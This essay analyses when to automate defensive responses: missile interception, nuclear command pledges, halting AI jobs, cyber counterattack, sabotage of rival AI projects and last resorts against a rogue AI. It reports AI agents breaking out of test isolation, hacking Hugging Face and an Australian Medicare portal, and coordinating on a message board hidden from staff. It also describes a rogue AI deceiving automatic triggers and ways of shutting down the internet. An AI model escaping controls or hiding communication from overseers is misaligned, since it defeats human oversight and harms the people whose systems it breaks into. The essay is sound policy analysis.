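Automating missile defence is easier to justify than automating retaliation. An interceptor can prevent the damage from a missile already in flight, so *B* can be large. If the system fires at a decoy or because of a sensor error, the usual loss is an interceptor. Missile defence can also make launch on warning less tempting, as Ford argued.

Some interceptions may leave no time for a person to approve them. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan the missile defence system now called Golden Dome. His executive order included interceptors in space that could hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. This phase lasts about three to five minutes for a long-range missile, and in that time the system has to detect the launch, identify a threat and reach the target. The order set no rule on whether a person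 must approve each interception.

A rocket carrying a satellite also has a boost phase, and early in the flight its path can resemble a missile's. If Golden Dome shot down a Russian or Chinese space launch by mistake, it might kill a crew. The country that launched the rocket could regard the shootdown as an attack, especially if the rocket carried a warning satellite. It might also mistake the interceptors for the start of a larger strike.

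A calculation shows how much depends on that reaction. Suppose there are 250 space launches a year, roughly the worldwide number in 2024, and an automatic defence mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. It would then shoot down a rocket about once every four years. Suppose also that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, that the defence would stop 90% of such attacks, and that waiting for human approval would always take too long to stop one.

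Automation then prevents 0.0009*B* of expected harm a year and adds 0.25*H*. It lowers total risk only if a mistaken interception does less than about 1/280 of the harm that a successful defence prevents. If a mistaken interception could do serious harm only by starting a nuclear war as destructive as the attack, automation would raise total risk whenever the chance of starting that war was more than about one in 280.

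With 250 space launches a year and an error rate of one in 100,000, the defence would shoot down a launch only once in 400 years, and automation could be worthwhile even if the chance of war were as high as 36%. But showing that the error rate was that low would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 1,200 years of launches.

Countries could reduce the danger by sharing launch schedules and having the defence ignore announced rockets. The Defense Science Board recommended similar protection for friendly aircraft after the Patriot accidents. The schedules would have to reach the system reliably, whereas the Russian radar crews in 1995 never received the launch notice. The system could still misjudge an unannounced launch. An enemy might also disguise a missile as an announced space launch, and the defence could then miss it.

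People could instead switch on automatic interception only during a crisis, as they could with Perimeter. A real attack is more likely during a crisis, but so is a violent reaction to a mistake.

### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The wording of these statements varies, and it determines which of the four steps (detecting, assessing, recommending and acting) a government may still automate.

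According to the Arms Control Association, the Trump administration promised in a May 2026 report on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both for "informing" and for "executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. An American law for the 2025 fiscal year, which the association also quotes, is narrower and requires "positive human actions" only in carrying out the president's decisions.

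In an unofficial translation, Russia's 2026 report on the same treaty describes human involvement and judgement as having "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and adds that the country's highest leaders exercise strict oversight. In 2024, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

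China's white paper of November 2025 calls for people to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. The white paper follows the 2024 statement by Xi and Biden.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025. The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

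| Commitment | Steps it covers | Steps it leaves open to automation |
|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2026 | A person must take part in assessing, recommending and acting | Detecting, and much of the work of assessing and recommending |
| US law for fiscal year 2025 | Acting | Detecting, assessing and recommending |
| Russia, 2026 | Acting, though the wording names no specific step | Detecting, assessing and recommending |
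| China, 2025 | Acting | Detecting, assessing and recommending |
| Resolution 80/23 | All four, through "control and oversight" | Potentially the first three, if oversight means only that a person can intervene |

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani list the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that an earlier vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

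The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the General Assembly should not debate the subject until the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. None of the opponents argued for letting machines launch nuclear weapons. China abstained for reasons similar to the opponents'. Pakistan thought the text left out risks outside nuclear command systems, as well as differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose.

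If governments keep them, all these commitments rule out a fully automatic nuclear launch. But a president could satisfy the American commitment after seeing only an AI-produced assessment that an officer had briefly reviewed. The commitments concern the use of nuclear weapons, so the United States could also automate interceptions by non-nuclear interceptors without breaking them.

It is unclear how the Pentagon applies its promise. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted by Futurism, said that as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command.

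In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but not sufficient. He proposes independent audits, regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations, and automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could block a response but not start one, like the electronic lock that could have stopped the Iranian crew in 2020.

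## Automated defences against cyberattack and dangerous AI

An automatic firebreak like those Kimball proposed would usually do little harm if it tripped by mistake. The same is true of some defences against hackers and dangerous AI, which only halt or isolate the defender's own computers. Other defences could do far more damage. A government might strike back at whoever seems responsible for a cyberattack, sabotage a rival country's AI project or, in an extreme emergency, try to shut down the whole internet.

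### Halting one's own systems

An AI developer can stop a dangerous model by halting the computing job that runs it. If the halt was unnecessary, the developer loses some computing time and engineers can restart the job. Even a much longer stop is reversible. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a pause after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

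When halts are this cheap, automation can lower total risk even if nearly all alarms are false. Suppose an AI developer has one false alarm a day and one real incident a year, in which an agent starts to break out of its test environment. A needless halt costs $20,000, and a timely halt to a real breakout prevents $20 million of damage. If staff have to approve each halt, they stop half of the real breakouts in time and halt the agent in 5% of the false alarms. An automatic system stops 95% of the real breakouts in time and halts the agent in every false alarm.

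Automation then adds 365 × 0.95 × $20,000, or about $6.9 million, to the expected yearly loss and saves 0.45 × $20 million, or $9 million. It would still lower total risk even with 470 false alarms for each real breakout. In the nuclear example, automation lowered total risk only if there were more than five real attacks for each false alarm.

The developer would also learn quickly how well the system worked. At one false alarm a day, the developer would have the 287 trials from the nuclear-warning test in under ten months, instead of about 335 years.

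In this example, automation is worthwhile only if a needless halt costs less than about $26,000, and a hospital or power company that relied on the halted model could easily lose more than that. An outsider who knew what triggered a halt might also trigger one on purpose to disrupt the company. If needless halts happened too often, staff might switch the system off, as the designers of Auto GCAS feared pilots would.

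A fast halt helps only if somebody or something notices the problem, so in the formula, automating the halt raises *p* only for incidents that the monitoring has caught. According to Fortune, OpenAI's agents had cooperated for months before the Hugging Face hack by leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know existed. The company had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". It has since expanded its monitoring, which now automatically escalates possible problems. Escalating an alarm to a person addresses missed threats by automating detection and part of the assessment, but keeps the human check.

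### Counterattack and the problem of attribution

Defenders can isolate a computer without knowing who broke into it, but to strike back they must identify the attacker, which is called attribution. Attribution is difficult because hackers often route their traffic through other people's computers, so the machine that appears to be attacking may belong to another victim. A counterattack therefore depends on judging both whether the intrusion is hostile and who is responsible.

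An intrusion in Australia in 2026 shows how both could go wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's own account:

- On 18 June, an OpenAI agent found a way to make a government server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without an account or password.
- In mid-August, OpenAI noticed the activity while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face incident.
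- On 10 September, OpenAI sent an email about it to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. Staff read it the next day.
- On 15 September, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber defence.
- On 22 September, the agency first contacted OpenAI for details.

The agent reached four government systems in all. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent opened both public and non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal.

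Australia's defences missed the intrusion, and the country did not learn of it for 84 days. An alert in June would have correctly identified an outsider running commands on a government server. But the commands might not have revealed whether they came from a company's wayward AI agent or a foreign intelligence service. Russian radar crews had a similar problem identifying a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

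Cutting off the portal would have been a sensible response to either kind of intruder. An automatic counterattack might have damaged the computers of an American company, or of a third party whose machines the agent had passed through. A person would also have struggled to identify the intruder, since even OpenAI did not know what had happened until mid-August, but could at least have decided to wait.

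The Hugging Face incident was also unintended. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target that company. Accidents like these are real intrusions, but classifying them as hostile attacks would be a false alarm. They will probably become more common as more companies use AI agents. The threat of a counterattack cannot deter them, because the people responsible do not know their agents are attacking anyone.

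The threshold rule can take account of attribution. Let *r* be the chance that an intrusion is hostile, and *g* the chance that the defender blames the right party if it is. A counterattack hits a real attacker with probability *rg*, so it reduces expected loss when:

*rg* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If *r* is 90% and *g* is 80%, the chance of hitting a real attacker is 72%. If a mistaken counterattack does as much harm as a correct one prevents, the threshold is 50%, so 72% is enough. If the mistake does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 80% and 72% is too low. A mistaken counterattack against a nuclear-armed state could do far more harm than that. Offensive software can also spread well beyond its target, as the NotPetya malware did in 2017.

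*B* is often small as well, because it should include only the damage that isolating the affected computers would not have prevented. Suppose a counterattack would avert as much loss as a mistaken one causes. Without isolation, the threshold would be 50%. If isolation already prevents 90% of that loss, *B* is a tenth of *H* and the threshold rises to 91%.

Counterattack becomes more useful when isolation cannot work, for example when an attack is spreading through thousands of private networks that the government does not control. Such attacks may become more common. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. Sulmeyer identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses and expects AI to change all three, though not equally.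 A higher rate of serious attacks would strengthen the case for a fast response but would not help a machine identify the attacker.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials and analysts might respond to an attack from an unknown source. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president.

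The scenario opens with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts the rest of the country, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

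In the first week, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

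The players considered these responses mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. If an automated system had attributed the attack to China in the first week and retaliated, it would have alienated the country whose help the players most wanted in the second week. A mistaken counterattack therefore harms the wrong target and also sacrifices cooperation against the real threat.

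Human decision-makers were not necessarily patient. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to respond more aggressively and take preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. They wanted better ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

They also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps are better suited to automation than a counterattack is, because they do not depend on identifying the attacker.

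Even so, isolating a country's own systems could be much more harmful than halting one company's AI job. An automatic rule that cut off water or power at every alarm would soon do more harm than most cyberattacks. In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide-scale shutdown. They wanted to know which systems were most at risk, how to switch off only those, and what the economic effects would be. Some thought the off switches would have to be built into the hardware, since an attacker could take over software switches.

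The four groups had 50 participants, about two-thirds of them analysts from RAND and elsewhere and the rest current or former officials. They role-played for two hours, and the RAND team made small changes to the scenario between runs. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what information decision-makers would want than of what a government would do. Still, every group found attribution central, and none could settle it in the scenario's first week.

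### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Some strategists think governments should be prepared to act before a dangerous AI exists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is meant to prevent any one state from gaining sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If a state made an aggressive bid for such control, its rivals would sabotage the project. Their methods could range from secretly spoiling a training run to physically destroying AI infrastructure.

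Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a project would threaten other states' survival whether or not its owner kept control of the AI. They hope the prospect of sabotage would deter states from attempting one, much as the prospect of nuclear retaliation deters attack. In their account, states decide whether to act.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage could stop the threat before it did any harm, so *B* might be very large. The mildest forms of sabotage also do limited damage. Spoiling a training run wastes money and time, although a government that discovered the sabotage might take it for the start of a wider attack.

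The difficulty is knowing when to act. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined the proposal in a 2025 RAND study, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with a suspicion "verging on paranoia", which could result in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also thought the threat lacked credibility, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state might also escape the threat by reaching superintelligence first and using it to prevent the attack.

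A government could not learn from its mistakes either. Everyone knows within half an hour that a missile warning was false, because no warheads land. But if a state destroyed a rival's data centres, nobody could be sure whether or when the project would have produced a superintelligence. Even after several attacks, governments would have no reliable count of false alarms from which to estimate *f* or *q*.

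Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended MAIM in a response to critics. The original paper already contains one answer to the objection, because it presents sabotage partly as a prediction that states "will not sit by quietly" while a rival races ahead and will act to disable projects that threaten them. If that is right, a government that rejects MAIM as a policy may still face sabotage from a frightened rival. But the prediction does not make the evidence any clearer, and it implies that states might attack on weak evidence. An automatic trigger would be especially hard to justify, because its designers would have to program a threshold that nobody has managed to define.

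Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and faster in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. On that view, a state that waits for better evidence loses little. The argument would be much weaker if AI improved itself so quickly that a clear threshold appeared. Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each improves its intelligence gathering, keeps developing AI, and makes its infrastructure harder to disable. Mazarr points out that stability in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to attack first.

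### Last resorts against a rogue AI

Governments would have even more drastic options if an AI had already escaped and spread around the world. Vermeer's RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. The study considers only an AI that poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the survival of the US government. Vermeer does not propose that a machine should trigger any of these options.

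The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. The strongest part of the pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions.

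Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field inside about tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly protected. Power grids are more vulnerable, but people depend on them too. Other countries could not tell the explosions from a nuclear first strike unless the United States had convincingly explained its purpose, and they might retaliate. A mistaken response to a rogue AI could therefore set off a false alarm of nuclear attack in every other nuclear-armed state.

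Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but engineers designed it to have no single point of failure. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The companies that carry most long-distance traffic could stop announcing the routes that data should take. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies, and most are probably based abroad.
- The operators of the 13 root servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep most of the system working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
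- Teams could physically disconnect the biggest exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would remain.

A shutdown would hinder the AI without removing it. People would have to organise the rest of the fight without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to operate.

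The remaining option is to release other AI systems against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options but calls them highly speculative. The limits that keep a hunter under human control might leave it too weak to win, although it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Without those limits, the hunter might become a second rogue AI.

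The collateral damage from these responses occurs whether the alarm is true or false, which changes the threshold. Let *L* be the loss the rogue AI would cause if nobody stopped it, *s* the chance that the response works, and *H* the collateral damage. Responding to a real threat then averts *sL* but also costs *H*, so *B* equals *sL* − *H*. Substituting this into the threshold rule shows that responding reduces expected loss when:

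*r* > *H* / (*sL*)

If the collateral damage were a fifth of the loss the AI would cause, and the response had a 30% chance of working, the response would be justified only if the alarm were more than two-thirds likely to be real. With a 20% chance of working, it would not be justified even if the alarm were certain to be real.

A rogue AI that might kill everyone would make *L* so large that, under the formula, drastic action could be worth almost any risk of collateral damage. But a nuclear war caused by the response could bring *H* much closer to *L*, which weakens the case for acting. The response could also make extinction more likely if the AI survived the pulse with its own shielded machines and backup copies, because people would have destroyed the computers and power stations they needed to fight it. Vermeer concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that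 governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and coordinating their plans beforehand.

### Speed and resilience

The best argument for automating any of these responses is that a dangerous AI could act faster than people can decide. By the second week of RAND's exercise, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. Suppose a rogue AI starts on one computer and its copies double every hour. Halting it within a minute would stop it on that first computer. If officials took a day to agree on a response, there could be nearly 17 million copies, provided the AI found enough computers to run them.

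This argument supports automating the early, mild responses. At the start, cutting off a few machines is enough, and doing so by mistake does little harm. Once the AI has spread around the world, none of the options Vermeer examined is likely to work reliably, no matter how quickly somebody triggers it.

If an AI hid until it had spread, the first alarm would come too late for an early halt to work. A drastic response might then be the only one left, and delay could matter a great deal. But an AI capable of taking over the world's networks might also be able to deceive or disable an automatic trigger. The AI could then block the response, or use it as a weapon by setting it off with false data when that would hurt people most.

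*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a way to reduce the pressure to act quickly. It deals mainly with rivalry between states over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. If each state believes that the first to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, the race could lead to conflict. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. Like a country that can ride out a nuclear attack, a country with resilient AI infrastructure would lose less by waiting, so it would have less reason to respond to an uncertain alarm.

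In the formula, resilience lowers *L*. It also lowers *B*, because a fast response has less damage left to prevent. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of the strategy, questions whether resilience would be as cheap as RAND suggests, given the expense of spreading out and hardening data centres during a fast technological race. It also argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons partly fails, because an AI, unlike a warhead, might improve itself. A country that withstood a rival's sudden advance could still be too far behind to recover.

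That is a serious objection, but it does not show that a faster attack would be safer. If an AI could improve that quickly, a government would have even less time to check whether an alarm was true, and a mistaken attack on a rival's data centres could still start a war. The objection is a better reason to build resilience before such an AI appears and to invest in detecting one early.

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy does not directly address an AI that has escaped everyone's control, but some of the same preparations would help against one. The players in RAND's exercise wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, along with communications that a rogue AI could not compromise. Backups would limit the damage from a rogue AI, a foreign cyberattack or a defender's own mistaken shutdown. They would therefore make it safer to automate halting and isolating computers, the responses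 that benefit most from speed.
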